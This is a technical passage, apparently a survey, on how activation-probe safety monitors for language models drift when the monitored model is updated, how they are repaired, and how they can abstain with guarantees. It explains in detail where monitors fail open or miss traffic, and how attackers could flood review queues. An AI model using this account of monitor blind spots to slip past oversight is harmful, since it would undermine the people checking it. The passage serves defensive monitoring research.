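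The stored prompts can be reused with the new model only if they still resemble the traffic and their labels describe the prompts rather than the model. A change in users or requests brings back all the earlier difficulties. The label "this prompt asks for malware" remains true whichever model receives the prompt, but "the model lied in its answer" may not be true of the new model.

Refitting isn't always practical. The operator may have kept some benign prompts but not the full training set, and a refitted probe has to be validated again. Most of the research is therefore about how much of the old monitor can be kept unchanged.

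### How far a fixed threshold drifts

Shire and Kim trained each linear probe on 4,000 labeled prompts and set its threshold to flag 1% of a separate set of benign prompts. They then replaced the language model with a public successor of the same size, without changing the probe or the threshold. They studied 16 updates of models with up to 9 billion parameters and tested two of the updates on a second dataset, for a total of 18 cases.

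In their terms, a monitor "fails closed" if its false-positive rate at least doubles and "fails open" if the rate falls to half or less. Of the 18 cases, ten failed closed and one failed open. The table shows six of the 18. A "base" model has learned only to continue text, and an "instruct" model has had further training to follow instructions.

| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | True-positive rate | AUROC |
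|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Tulu-3-8B, last training stage | 0.9 | 83% → 81% | 0.987 → 0.987 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

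In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The factor of 17.4 is larger than the ratio of these two rates because it averages the ratios from 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts.) If 0.1% of requests were harmful, the share of flags that were correct would fall from about 4% to 0.5%. Yet AUROC fell by only 0.0058, the largest change in any of the 18 cases.

The case in the last row is more dangerous because the probe's true-positive rate fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. It was the only case that failed open, so we can't estimate from it how often updates cause this kind of failure. In all ten cases that failed closed, the true-positive rate rose, so the problem was extra false alarms.

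A looser threshold is not clearly safer. With a 5% target, only five cases failed closed and the same one failed open, but the cases that no longer counted as failures had only moved from just above the twofold cutoff to just below it.

All of these results are descriptive, meaning Shire and Kim had not predicted them in advance. They had registered predictions for other results, as dated entries in their own repository, not in a public registry.

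The 18 cases also come from two groups. The first has nine cases that start from base models reading raw prompts, and eight of these cases failed closed. The second has nine cases, mostly involving instruct models that read prompts in a chat format, and three of these cases failed. Because the groups differ in both the type of update and the prompt format, it is impossible to tell which difference matters. Shire and Kim fixed a selection rule in advance only for the second group. Some updates also changed the model's configuration or the text that the chat format adds.

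How the probe reads the prompt also matters. Most of the second group's probes averaged hidden states over the user's message. When the researchers used the last position of the formatted prompt instead, none of that group failed closed, but two more cases failed open. They also reselected the layer for this test, so the reading position may not be the only cause.

They also fine-tuned one Mistral model using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. As they had predicted in their registration, training on a safety dataset disturbed the probe more than training on general instructions did, at each of three training lengths. After 25 steps, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target with the safety data and 1.6 times with the general data. The safety training seems to have moved benign prompts toward the side that the probe treats as harmful. There was only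 one training run for each dataset, but the result is a reason not to assume that a safety update is harmless to the monitor.

### Two numbers explain most of the drift

A simple model accounts for most of these changes. Let μ₀ and σ₀ be the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ the same quantities afterwards. The model assumes that the update moves and stretches the whole set of benign scores without otherwise changing its shape, so an old score s becomes

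s′ = μ₁ + (s − μ₀)·σ₁/σ₀

The predicted false-positive rate is the share of these new scores at or above the old threshold.

In the first section's example, benign scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the threshold is 2.33. If an update raises the mean to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.2, the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 6.4%. The higher mean alone would raise it to 3.4%, and the wider spread alone to 2.6%. Modest changes in the scores have a large effect on this rate because the threshold is far out in the tail.

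Shire and Kim registered their predictions about this model before they had any evaluation scores for the second group of updates. The model predicted the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 combinations of update and layer. A version that used only the change in the mean did so in 46. Both were less accurate in the 22 combinations where the rate changed substantially, with the full model within that factor in 17 and the simpler one in 9. Shire and Kim chose this subset after seeing the scores, so that comparison is descriptive.

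This model explains a change but doesn't forecast it, because it uses the new scores of the same prompts whose false-positive rate it calculates. For a practical check, Shire and Kim computed the means and standard deviations on the stored benign prompts that had set the threshold, and tested the result on other benign prompts. The check estimates how many times larger or smaller the false-positive rate has become:

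G = Φ̄((T − μ₁)/σ₁) / Φ̄((T − μ₀)/σ₀)

Here T is the threshold and Φ̄(z) is the share of a standard bell curve above z. The check raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the example above, G is 6.4.

They compared several checks on 156 combinations of update and layer from the first group. "Damaged" means the actual false-positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. The AUROC check raises an alarm if AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70, two criteria taken from *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026).

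| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on stored labeled prompts | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated change in false-positive rate (G) | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Counting flags on the stored benign prompts | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Any change in the distribution of benign scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

These percentages are descriptive. G does no better than the more obvious check of counting how many stored benign prompts now reach the threshold. The last check, a standard statistical test for whether two samples differ, raises too many alarms because most updates change the scores, often harmlessly.

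Shire and Kim also tried the confidence-based method of Garg and colleagues, adapted to the threshold. It flagged only 47.9% of the damaged cases, but it was slightly better than G at ranking cases by how likely they were to be damaged. They had registered the opposite prediction about the ranking. Their other registered prediction was correct. Neither this method nor the statistical test matched G on both columns of the table.

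G is computed only from benign scores, so it does not directly measure missed attacks. To measure those, the operator also has to run stored harmful prompts through the new model.

### Four ways to repair the probe

Shire and Kim tested four repairs that need no new labels. The table shows the false-positive rate after each repair, as a multiple of the 1% target, for the nine cases in the first group. The "live traffic" was a simulated pool of 1,000 prompts.

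| Repair | Data | False-positive rate ÷ target |
|---|---|---|
| Re-set the threshold | Stored benign prompts | 0.98 to 1.02 |
| Quantile transfer | Live traffic, 1% harmful before and after | 0.98 to 1.09 |
| Quantile transfer | Live traffic, 1% harmful before and 5% after | 0.12 to 0.31 |
| Restandardize the features | Stored training prompts, half of them harmful | 1.01 to 1.71 |
| Restandardize the features | Live traffic, 1% harmful | 4.7 to 24.4 |
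| Map new hidden states to old ones | Stored benign prompts | Off by more than a factor of 1.5 in 6 or 9 of 9 cases, depending on the map |

**Re-setting the threshold** is the simplest fix. The operator runs the stored benign prompts through the new model, sorts their scores, and sets the threshold at the score that 1% of them reach, which is about the tenth-highest of 1,000. The figures in the table are averages over many random splits, and a single re-set is less exact. With 1,000 prompts, the sampling error is about 0.3 percentage points, so the true false-positive rate could easily be 0.7% or 1.3%.

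Re-setting restores the false-positive rate but not necessarily the true-positive rate. After the Mistral update in the first row of the earlier table, the re-set probe caught 35% of harmful prompts, down from 40%. On the second dataset it caught 63%, down from 71%. In the other seven cases, detection stayed close to its old level or improved.

Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, applies the same idea to every threshold at once. At each release, the method uses only benign samples to refit a map from raw scores to false-positive rates. Other systems can then keep their settings across releases, such as blocking at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, alerting at 1% and escalating at 10%. The method suits security because attacks change quickly while benign data stay comparatively stable.

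The benign prompts must come from the population the operator cares about. Shire and Kim describe a concurrent study, *The Base Case* (2026), in which matching on benign inputs from a different population left the false-positive rate off target. The operator must also protect stored prompts and any other reference data from tampering.

**Quantile transfer** replaces the benign prompts with unlabeled traffic. If the old threshold flagged the top 1.8% of traffic, the new threshold is the score that flags the top 1.8% under the new model. Because this keeps the flag rate constant, a change in prevalence is very damaging. When harmful traffic becomes more common, the threshold has to rise to keep the flag rate from rising. For example, a monitor with a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 1.79% of traffic when 1% is harmful. If 5% is harmful after the update, a monitor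 that still flags 1.79% can catch at most 36% of the harmful traffic, even if it makes no false alarms.

Shire and Kim measured this effect. When prevalence rose from 1% to 5%, the monitor caught 21% to 23% of harmful prompts on one dataset and 31% to 32% on the other. When prevalence rose to 25%, it caught less than 7% in every case. An operator can avoid this problem by saving one batch of traffic and scoring it with both models, because prevalence is then the same for both.

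**Restandardizing** applies AdaBN's idea to the probe's input. The operator re-estimates each feature's mean and standard deviation under the new model. This worked fairly well with the original training prompts, half of which were harmful. With live traffic it overshot badly, and in eight of the nine cases the result was worse than no repair.

The overshoot occurs because the training data and the deployment traffic have different class mixes. Suppose benign prompts have a mean score of 0 and harmful ones 3.17, so the average over balanced training data is about 1.59. In traffic that is 1% harmful, the average is 0.03. Recentering the probe on this traffic moves that average up to the training average, which raises every score by about 1.55. With a threshold of 2.33, the false-positive rate rises from 1% to about 22%, even if the new model's hidden states are identical to the old ones. Shire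 and Kim found overshoots of five- to tenfold on the dataset where the classes were harder to separate, and of 22- and 24-fold on the other.

**Realignment** leaves the probe alone and translates its input. The operator runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a linear map A that turns new hidden states into old ones, and scores each new prompt as

w·A(h_new(x)) + b

with the old weights w and constant b. The prompts need no labels, but the operator must have hidden states from both models.

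Shire and Kim fitted two types of map for two groups of public updates and one group of their own fine-tuned models, with nine cases in each group. The first type could be any linear map, with a penalty on large coefficients, and it left the false-positive rate off by more than a factor of 1.5 in every case. The second type allowed only rotations and reflections, and it missed by that much in six, four and three cases respectively. They had registered a prediction of at least six misses per group for both types, so the second type did better than expected in two groups. A map that is accurate on average across thousands of features can still be slightly off along the one direction that the probe reads, and a slight error there matters a great deal when the threshold is set for the top 1%.

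### Why AUROC can recover when the threshold does not

Duan judged realignment much more favorably. The study covered two language models, four kinds of probe and twelve updates. Some updates quantized the model, storing its weights with less precision to save memory, and others fine-tuned it with LoRA or a variant.

After quantization, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in only 1.9% of tests, and no probe ended up below 0.70. After fine-tuning, it fell by that much in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the method, and about one probe in seven ended up below 0.70. Drops that large occurred in 57% of tests of probes for private personal information, compared with 8% for probes that distinguish requests a model should refuse from harmless lookalikes. The model usually still contained the information the probe needed. In a smaller check of 42 cases, retraining the probe recovered a median of 98% of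 the lost AUROC.

Duan then tried realignment on 216 cases, and it succeeded in all 111 that needed repair. It raised the privacy probes' AUROC to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 on the original model. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes much worse, so the gain came from matching the two models' hidden states.

But Duan counts a repair as a success if it recovers at least half of the lost AUROC or raises AUROC above 0.70. Duan did not measure the false-positive rate at the old threshold, which could be wrong even if the realigned probe ranked prompts perfectly. By Duan's criteria, none of Shire and Kim's 18 cases needed repair, not even the one with a false-positive rate of 15%.

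An update to the monitored model can also worsen a probe's ranking. Re-setting the threshold can't fix this, because it doesn't change the order of any scores. It would return the false-positive rate to 1% but leave the true-positive rate low. If an update damages both the ranking and the threshold, it makes sense to realign or refit the probe before re-setting the threshold.

A probe can rank prompts almost as well as before and still catch fewer harmful ones at a strict threshold. In Duan's tests, the median AUROC of the harmfulness probes fell by only 0.024, but the share of harmful prompts they caught at a false-positive rate of 1% fell by 10 percentage points.

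The two studies also differ on how much fine-tuning harms ranking. Duan's median loss with LoRA was 0.037, about four times the loss in Shire and Kim's LoRA experiments. The studies used different models, data and amounts of training, and Shire and Kim say they cannot explain the gap. Neither result is necessarily typical of all fine-tuning.

An operator with many probes may not have time to check all of them immediately. Duan trained a predictor to estimate how an update would change a probe's AUROC, using facts available beforehand, such as the probe's original accuracy and the type of update. For types of update it had never seen, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual changes, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average. The predictions are accurate enough to decide which probes to check first, but not to replace the checks.

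*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) shows that a good ranking result can easily hide a problem with the threshold. The study applied probes from four base models to two successors of each, the developer's instruct model and a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning. The direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUROC on the main test set changed by no more than 0.027. A measured change in the hidden states is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe still works.

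Tsatsos concludes that the probes can be reused. However, on the base models, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that merely sound harmful at their default threshold. On the models trained on reasoning, they flagged 38% to 68%. The update caused this increase but not the high starting rate, since nobody had tuned the threshold to a target rate. Tsatsos recommends recalibrating thresholds on each new dataset.

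### Moving a probe to an unrelated model

A company may also switch to a model from another family, whose hidden states have a different length and unrelated coordinates. An old probe can't read these at all. Bakker and Louizos get around this by describing each example by its position relative to a fixed set of reference examples, called anchors. For anchors a₁ to aₖ, the probe's input is

r(x) = [ angle(h(x), h(a₁)), …, angle(h(x), h(aₖ)) ]

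where h(x) joins together the hidden states from every layer. Each model has its own h, but r(x) always has k entries with the same meaning. A probe trained on one model's angles can therefore read another's, after the operator runs the unlabeled anchors through the new model once.

Moving a relative probe to a new model works if the two models represent the same examples as similar. In tests of predicting whether a model's answer is unsafe, relative probes trained and tested on the same model had AUROCs of 0.949 and 0.875 on two datasets, while probes moved from another model reached 0.864 and 0.836. On models from families outside the original pool, AUROCs ranged from 0.575 to 0.876. The lowest figures are imprecise because they come from newer models that gave very few unsafe answers. Even so, an operator with no labels would not know in advance whether a given move would succeed.

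Relative probes also degraded less when the same model was fine-tuned. After the model was trained on refusals, ordinary probes lost 0.048 to 0.098 AUROC on average, while relative probes lost 0.001 to 0.042. Surprisingly, recomputing the anchors with the updated model did not reliably help, and keeping the original model's anchor vectors gave the best results.

As in Duan's study, the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate fell more than AUROC did. In one task, where the probe predicted whether a model would judge its own answer to be safe, moving the probe to another model lowered AUROC from 0.998 to 0.890 and the true-positive rate at a 10% false-positive rate from 99.5% to 76.0%. Bakker and Louizos don't test whether a threshold chosen on one model gives the same false-positive rate on another, so an operator who moves a relative probe should assume that it doesn't.

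### When the label depends on the model

The unsafe-answer task differs from prompt classification because a new model writes new answers. The old model may have answered a stored prompt with bomb-making instructions while the new one refuses, in which case the old label no longer applies. Labels for probes that detect deception or incorrect answers can become outdated in the same way. Resetting the threshold on stored examples then requires a person or another classifier to label the new model's answers.

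*Rankings Survive, Scales Drift* (2026), an anonymous conference submission that Shire and Kim discuss, studies probes that predict errors by a model that handles images and text. Shire and Kim report that further training of the model mostly moved all of a probe's scores up or down together, so the ranking survived but the stated probabilities became wrong. The submission recenters the scores using unlabeled inputs, which works if every input's score shifts by the same amount. It also shows that no correction computed from unlabeled scores alone can be calibrated for every update.

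The reason is that, as with the flag rate, the same unlabeled scores can have more than one explanation. If a probe's average predicted error rate rises from 10% to 20% after an update, the scores may have drifted, or the new model may really make twice as many errors.

Shire and Kim's repair doesn't contradict this result. It uses prompts known to be benign whichever model receives them, and it is meant only to restore the false-positive rate, which depends only on benign scores. If the label depends on the new model's behavior, an operator can still restore that rate by labeling a few hundred of the model's harmless answers, although a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate would then depend on only a few of the highest scores.

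## Can a monitor earn a guarantee by abstaining?

The impossibility theorems apply to monitors that must give a verdict on every example. A monitor that may abstain can instead look for deployment examples whose verdict can't be determined from the source labels, pass those to a person or a stricter check, and answer the rest. A monitor using conformal prediction sets can also abstain, by including both labels in the set, but its guarantee under covariate shift requires overlap, which the methods in this section don't need.

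Most of these methods are transductive, meaning that they see the whole unlabeled batch before giving any verdicts. This helps because some problems are visible only in the batch. Suppose an attacker finds a harmful request that the monitor confidently passes and posts it online, and a thousand people send it with small changes. The cluster of similar requests looks unusual even though no single copy does. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) points out that repeating a single mistake like this can raise the error rate of any fixed classifier.

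### Errors in deployment, rejections on source data

Goldwasser and colleagues' method produces a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which it answers. It rejects everything outside S. If f(x) is the correct verdict on x, the two measures are:

deployment error = probability, for x drawn from q, that x is in S and h(x) ≠ f(x)

source rejection = probability, for x drawn from p, that x is not in S

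It may seem odd to count rejections on source data when the reviewers will be reading deployment data. But no method can promise few rejections in deployment, because all of the traffic might be new. Limiting source rejection rules out the trivial solution of rejecting everything, and it also gives a relative limit:

deployment rejection ≤ source rejection + TV(p, q)

TV is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common.

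The deployment error is measured over all deployment examples, not just the ones the monitor answers, so a monitor that abstains on 99% of examples and is wrong about the rest has a deployment error of only 1%.

### How Rejectron chooses what to reject

The algorithm, called Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Fit a classifier h to the source labels.
2. Find another classifier in the same class H that agrees with h on every source example and disagrees with it on as many of the remaining deployment examples as possible.
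3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the batch, reject every input on which they differ and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Ordinary training can carry out step 2. With n source and n deployment examples, the operator labels each source example with h's verdict and includes it n + 1 times, then labels each remaining deployment example with the opposite of h's verdict and includes it once. The classifier that makes the fewest errors on this dataset is the one step 2 needs, because a mistake on one source example counts for more than mistakes on all the deployment examples together.

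Suppose each input has one feature between 0 and 1, and H contains the rules that flag everything above some cutoff. The source data have 850 benign examples below 0.3, 150 harmful ones above 0.7, and nothing in between. Any cutoff from 0.3 to 0.7 fits them perfectly, and training happens to choose 0.5. The deployment batch looks like this:

| Feature | Source examples | Deployment examples | Rejectron |
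|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 850, all benign | 600 | Passes them |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 0 | 200 | Rejects them in round 1 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0 | 100 | Rejects them in round 2 |
| Above 0.7 | 150, all harmful | 100 | Flags them |

In round 1, a cutoff of 0.3 agrees with h on all the source data but disagrees on 200 deployment examples. In round 2, a cutoff of 0.7 disagrees on another 100. After that, every cutoff that fits the source data agrees with h on the remaining examples, so the algorithm stops. If the correct rule is a cutoff, all 700 verdicts are right. A monitor that had to answer everything could have been wrong about 200 examples.

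The general proof uses the same idea. The classifiers considered in step 2 include the correct rule f. If h answered more than a fraction ε of the batch incorrectly, f would disagree with it on all of those examples, and the algorithm could not have stopped. Rejectron also never rejects a source example, so with enough source data it rarely rejects new examples of the same kinds.

### What the bound promises

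With n labeled source examples and n unlabeled deployment examples, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

deployment error ≤ 2ε\* and source rejection ≤ ε\*

where ε\* = √( 8V·ln(2n) / n ) + 8·ln(16/δ) / n

and V is the VC dimension of H, as before. The theorem assumes that a single rule f gives the correct label in both settings, that f belongs to H, that the source labels contain no mistakes, and that training finds the best classifier in H. It assumes nothing about how p and q are related. A similar bound holds even if an attacker who knows the source data, h and the algorithm chooses the deployment batch.

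For a single cutoff (V = 1), 10,000 examples of each kind and δ = 5%, ε\* is 9.4%, so the deployment error is at most 19%. For a linear probe that reads 4,096 numbers, a million examples of each kind give no guarantee, and a billion limit the deployment error to about 5%. A better algorithm couldn't improve much on this in general, because for some classes the two measures must add up to at least a constant times √(V/n).

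An operator can choose a smaller ε to reduce errors, but this increases rejections. The bound requires about 390,000 labeled examples to limit errors to 0.1% of the batch and rejections of familiar traffic to 10%, even for a single cutoff. If 0.1% of traffic is harmful, a monitor that missed every attack would still meet the error limit.

The bound also gets worse if no rule in H is perfect. If the best rule may be wrong on up to a fraction η of cases in each setting, no method can guarantee that both measures are below √(η/8). This limit is 3.5% when η is 1% and 10% when η is 8%. An η of 8% is plausible if reviewers often disagree about what counts as harmful.

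### Why this doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems

In one of Ben-David and colleagues' examples, all of the source data are at 0.9 and benign, and all of the deployment data are at 0.5. Cutoffs that fit the source data disagree about 0.5, so Rejectron rejects the whole batch. The theorem shows that a monitor can't determine whether to flag this traffic. Rejectron avoids errors by abstaining on all of it, which makes its rejection rate 100%.

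Abstaining doesn't help in the other example, where benign source points and harmful deployment points alternate along a line. With six points of each kind, a cutoff that passes every source point can flag at most one deployment point. Rejectron therefore rejects at most one harmful point and passes at least five. The guarantee fails because the correct rule isn't a cutoff and so isn't in H.

The operator could choose a more flexible class that includes the alternating rule. But a class that can flag any combination of the points also contains a classifier that fits the source data and disagrees with h on every deployment point, so Rejectron would reject them all. A larger class is more likely to contain the correct rule, but it also leads to more rejections.

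### Putting a price on abstention

*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) assigns a loss of 1 to every error and a fixed loss α to every abstention. Its method chooses abstentions to minimize the worst-case total loss over all classifiers that fit the source labels. This calculation needs only the source labels and the unlabeled batch.

In the cutoff example with α = 0.1, abstaining on all 300 unfamiliar examples gives a loss of 30. Answering them all could give a loss of 200. Abstaining on only the 200 examples between 0.3 and 0.5 could give a loss of 120, with 20 from the abstentions and 100 from possible errors above 0.5.

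Under the same assumptions about f, Kalai and Kanade prove that

expected cost per example ≤ α·TV(p, q) + 2V·log₂(3n) / n

For a single cutoff and 10,000 examples of each kind, the second term is 0.3%. It shrinks in proportion to 1/n, much faster than Rejectron's bound does, because keeping source rejections low is no longer a separate goal.

The first term can be larger than necessary because it also counts familiar inputs that have become more common. In the earlier example where security questions grew from 10% to 50% of traffic, TV is 40%, so with α = 0.1 the bound is 4.3%. A refined bound counts only traffic that is more than k times as common as in the source data in its first term, and multiplies the second term by k. With k = 5, the bound falls to 1.5%. No choice of k removes the chemistry questions from the first term, because the source data contained none.

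Abstaining whenever two classifiers that fit the source data disagree isn't enough. Kalai and Kanade note that this rule can reject every example even when the data distribution hasn't changed.

### Accepting or refusing the whole batch

Finding the best classifier in a class can take an impractical amount of computation, even for linear rules. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, looked for efficient algorithms by making abstention coarser. Their method either refuses the whole deployment distribution or accepts it and returns a classifier. It has to meet two conditions with high probability:

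- *Soundness*: if it accepts, the classifier's deployment error is at most ε.
- *Completeness*: if source and deployment inputs have the same distribution, it accepts.

One version of the test compares moments, which are averages of the features and of products of up to k features. If any moment differs noticeably between source and deployment, the method abstains. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree k to the source labels and uses its sign as the verdict. This works for rules that lie between two polynomials whose values are close on average. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If enough moments match, polynomials that are close on source data must also be close in deployment, so the error stays low there too.

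The method assumes nothing about deployment inputs, but it needs source inputs with a known, convenient distribution, such as a bell curve in every direction. A language model's hidden states are unlikely to have one. The number of moments is also a problem, since 4,096 features and products of up to four give about 12 trillion.

A test can satisfy both conditions and still be useless if it refuses whenever anything has changed. In *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024) note that moment tests could refuse after a shift much smaller than the permitted error. Their tests tolerate moderate shifts. They also gave the first efficient algorithms for rejecting individual examples, again for convenient source distributions. These algorithms repeatedly remove regions that contain far more deployment data than the source distribution would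 produce.

Later work extended these methods to more kinds of rules. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives whole-batch tests for some neural networks with a fixed number of layers. The running time is polynomial for networks with one hidden layer of logistic units, but for deeper networks it can grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that rejects individual examples for DNFs, which are rules such as "flag if A and B, or if C and D". For a DNF with s clauses and d yes-or-no features, the exponent of d in the running time fell from roughly √s to (log s)². The error bound is loose when even the best rule makes mistakes. If that rule is wrong 1% of the time in each setting, and the operator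 accepts a source rejection rate of 10%, the guaranteed limit on deployment error is about 21%.

Other results show that these assumptions about the source data are hard to avoid. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) proved that without them, rejecting individual examples is as hard as learning from data in which one class has arbitrary label errors. Even for rules as simple as "flag if A and B and C", an efficient method would solve the long-standing problem of learning DNFs efficiently. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) showed that any efficient method for refusing whole batches that works for every source distribution can be turned into one that rejects individual examples. Refusing whole batches is therefore no easier, and linear rules face the same barrier.

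A convenient source distribution isn't always enough either. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan prove that any whole-batch method for convex regions (shapes without dents or holes) needs time exponential in the number of features. Ordinary learning is considerably faster for these regions.

Klivans, Patel and colleagues overcome the barrier for linear rules with an efficient algorithm that works for any source distribution if it can request labels for points of its own choosing before it sees the deployment data. For a text classifier, an expert could label a made-up prompt. But for an activation probe, the points would be lists of thousands of numbers, which no expert can judge as harmful or harmless.

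### A missing feature triggers no rejections

Abstention works well when two features that always agreed in the source data disagree in deployment. In the earlier example, a rule based on stored passwords and one based on new accounts both fit the source data but disagree on 20% of deployment commands. If H contains both rules, Rejectron finds the disagreement and rejects those commands, so the operator doesn't have to guess which rule is right.

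But Rejectron can't find any disagreement if the monitor's input lacks the feature that separates harmful runs from harmless ones. In the earlier example, the monitor sees a command that deletes a database but not the machine's name. Suppose all the source examples ran on test machines, where the command was harmless, and 40% of the deployment runs are on production machines, where it is harmful. Any classifier that agrees with h on the source runs must also agree with it on the deployment runs, because the input is the same. Rejectron therefore passes every run and is wrong about 40% of them.

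The theorem is still true, but it does not apply here because it assumes that each representation has one correct verdict. The same representation is harmful on one machine and harmless on another. The source data do not reveal this problem, because a monitor that allows the command makes no errors on them.

A whole-batch test does no better. If the mix of commands hasn't changed, the completeness condition requires the test to accept the batch. Versions of the theory that don't assume a perfect rule limit the deployment error to ε plus a multiple of λ, the joint error of the best single classifier. On these runs λ is 40%, so the guarantee is true but useless, and the operator can't tell that from unlabeled data.

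Newer theory tightens the other parts of the bound but not λ. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) replaces the source error and the measurable shift with a single quantity. This is the largest value, over all classifiers in H, of the rate at which h disagrees with the classifier in deployment minus that classifier's source error. The deployment error is at most this quantity plus λ. For the verdict-only monitor that flags 31% of deployment traffic, the quantity is 0.21, compared with 0.25 for the two older terms together. This lowers the bounds under the three explanations from 49%, 51% and 45% to 45%, 47% and 41%, but the operator still doesn't know which explanation applies.

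### The cost in review work

Suppose a company handles a million exchanges a day, of which 5% are unlike anything in the source data. If the monitor rejects all of those and 2% of the familiar ones, it sends 69,000 exchanges a day to human reviewers. At two minutes each, reading them takes 2,300 hours, or nearly 290 people working eight-hour shifts. If one rejected exchange in a thousand is harmful, reviewers spend about 33 hours for each attack they find, which is worthwhile only if missing an attack would do more damage than a thousand reviews are worth.

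If a larger model settled 99% of the rejected exchanges, people would have to read only 690 a day, which three reviewers could manage. But the guarantee covers only the first monitor's verdicts. The larger model would be judging traffic that the source data don't cover, and the theory doesn't establish how often it would be right.

The review workload should fall if reviewers' decisions become new source labels. In the cutoff example, nine well-chosen labels can settle all 300 rejected examples, because each label can halve the range of possible cutoffs. Real monitors need more labels, but labeling even a sample of a new kind of traffic can stop a monitor from rejecting all of it the next day.

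Users also affect how much traffic needs review. Anyone who can generate a lot of unfamiliar but harmless traffic can fill the review queue, and an attacker might do this to hide a few harmful requests or to make the company turn the system off.

A monitor that guards a chat also can't wait for a full batch. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running such a method daily and acting on the results afterwards. That would be too late to block an answer, but the operator could still suspend an account. The operator could also apply yesterday's set S to today's traffic, and the guarantee still holds as long as the distribution hasn't changed.

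### Has anyone tried this on a large monitor?

The published experiments are much smaller. Goldwasser and colleagues trained a random forest and a small neural network on images of eight lowercase handwritten letters. Half of each deployment batch was ordinary letters, and the other half was either capital letters or thousands of barely altered copies of eight images that the classifier had misread. They used a simplified method that trains a second classifier to tell source images from deployment images and rejects those that clearly belong to deployment. With a suitable cutoff, it rejected few ordinary letters and made few errors on either batch. A method that abstains without looking at the batch handled the capitals well but rejected only 24% of the batch containing the altered copies.

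The simplified method has no guarantee. Kalai and Kanade give an example with linear rules through the origin, where the source data lie at two opposite points and deployment adds two more opposite points in another direction. The new points should be rejected, but every such rule puts the two points of each pair on opposite sides, so none can separate the new pair from the old one. The remedy is to divide the inputs by h's output first, then look for new traffic within each part.

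Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, adapted Rejectron to neural networks and boosted decision trees, and tested it on images and tabular data. They used the disagreements mainly to detect harmful shift in the dataset as a whole. They weighted the source examples instead of copying them repeatedly, because copying would turn 10,000 examples into about 100 million in each round. They also note that Rejectron has no protection against overfitting. In 2026, *Learning When to Stop* extended Rejectron from single examples to sequences of actions, which are closer to what a monitor of AI agents has to judge. None of these experiments tested a language-model safety monitor.

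Overfitting is probably the main obstacle to earning a guarantee by abstaining. A linear probe with 4,096 inputs can fit any labels on 4,097 examples, unless the examples are specially arranged. With 4,000 source prompts, as in Shire and Kim's study, some probe agrees with h on all of them and disagrees on every prompt in a deployment batch of up to 97. Rejectron would reject that whole batch even if the distribution of prompts had not changed. A fine-tuned language model is far more flexible than a linear probe, so it would need a much larger batch or a limit on which alternative classifiers are considered. Such a limit would reduce the rejections, but the guarantee would then depend on the correct classifier being among those still considered.

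## How can an operator check a monitor with few or no labels?

When no theorem guarantees a monitor's verdicts, the operator can still try to find out how often they are wrong. Whether the traffic has changed is a separate question, because many changes do no harm. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate statistical test for each. The paper is about medical AI, where one review found that only 9% of the tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after deployment. It also lists the scarcity of labels as an open problem. Leong's alarm tests only whether the scores have changed. Other methods aim to detect a rise in errors, and some need no deployment labels.

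### Estimating the error from confidence

Garg and colleagues, who proved that no method can estimate accuracy under every kind of shift, also proposed one that often works. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) uses the monitor's confidence in each verdict, such as the probability it gives to the label it chose. It has three steps:

1. Measure the monitor's error rate on labeled source data that the developers did not use for training.
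2. Find the confidence level t such that the share of source verdicts below t equals this error rate.
3. Estimate the deployment error as the share of deployment verdicts below t.

Suppose the monitor is wrong on 500 of 10,000 source exchanges, and its 500 least confident verdicts are those with confidence below 80%. If 12% of its deployment verdicts have confidence below 80%, its estimated error rate in deployment is 12%.

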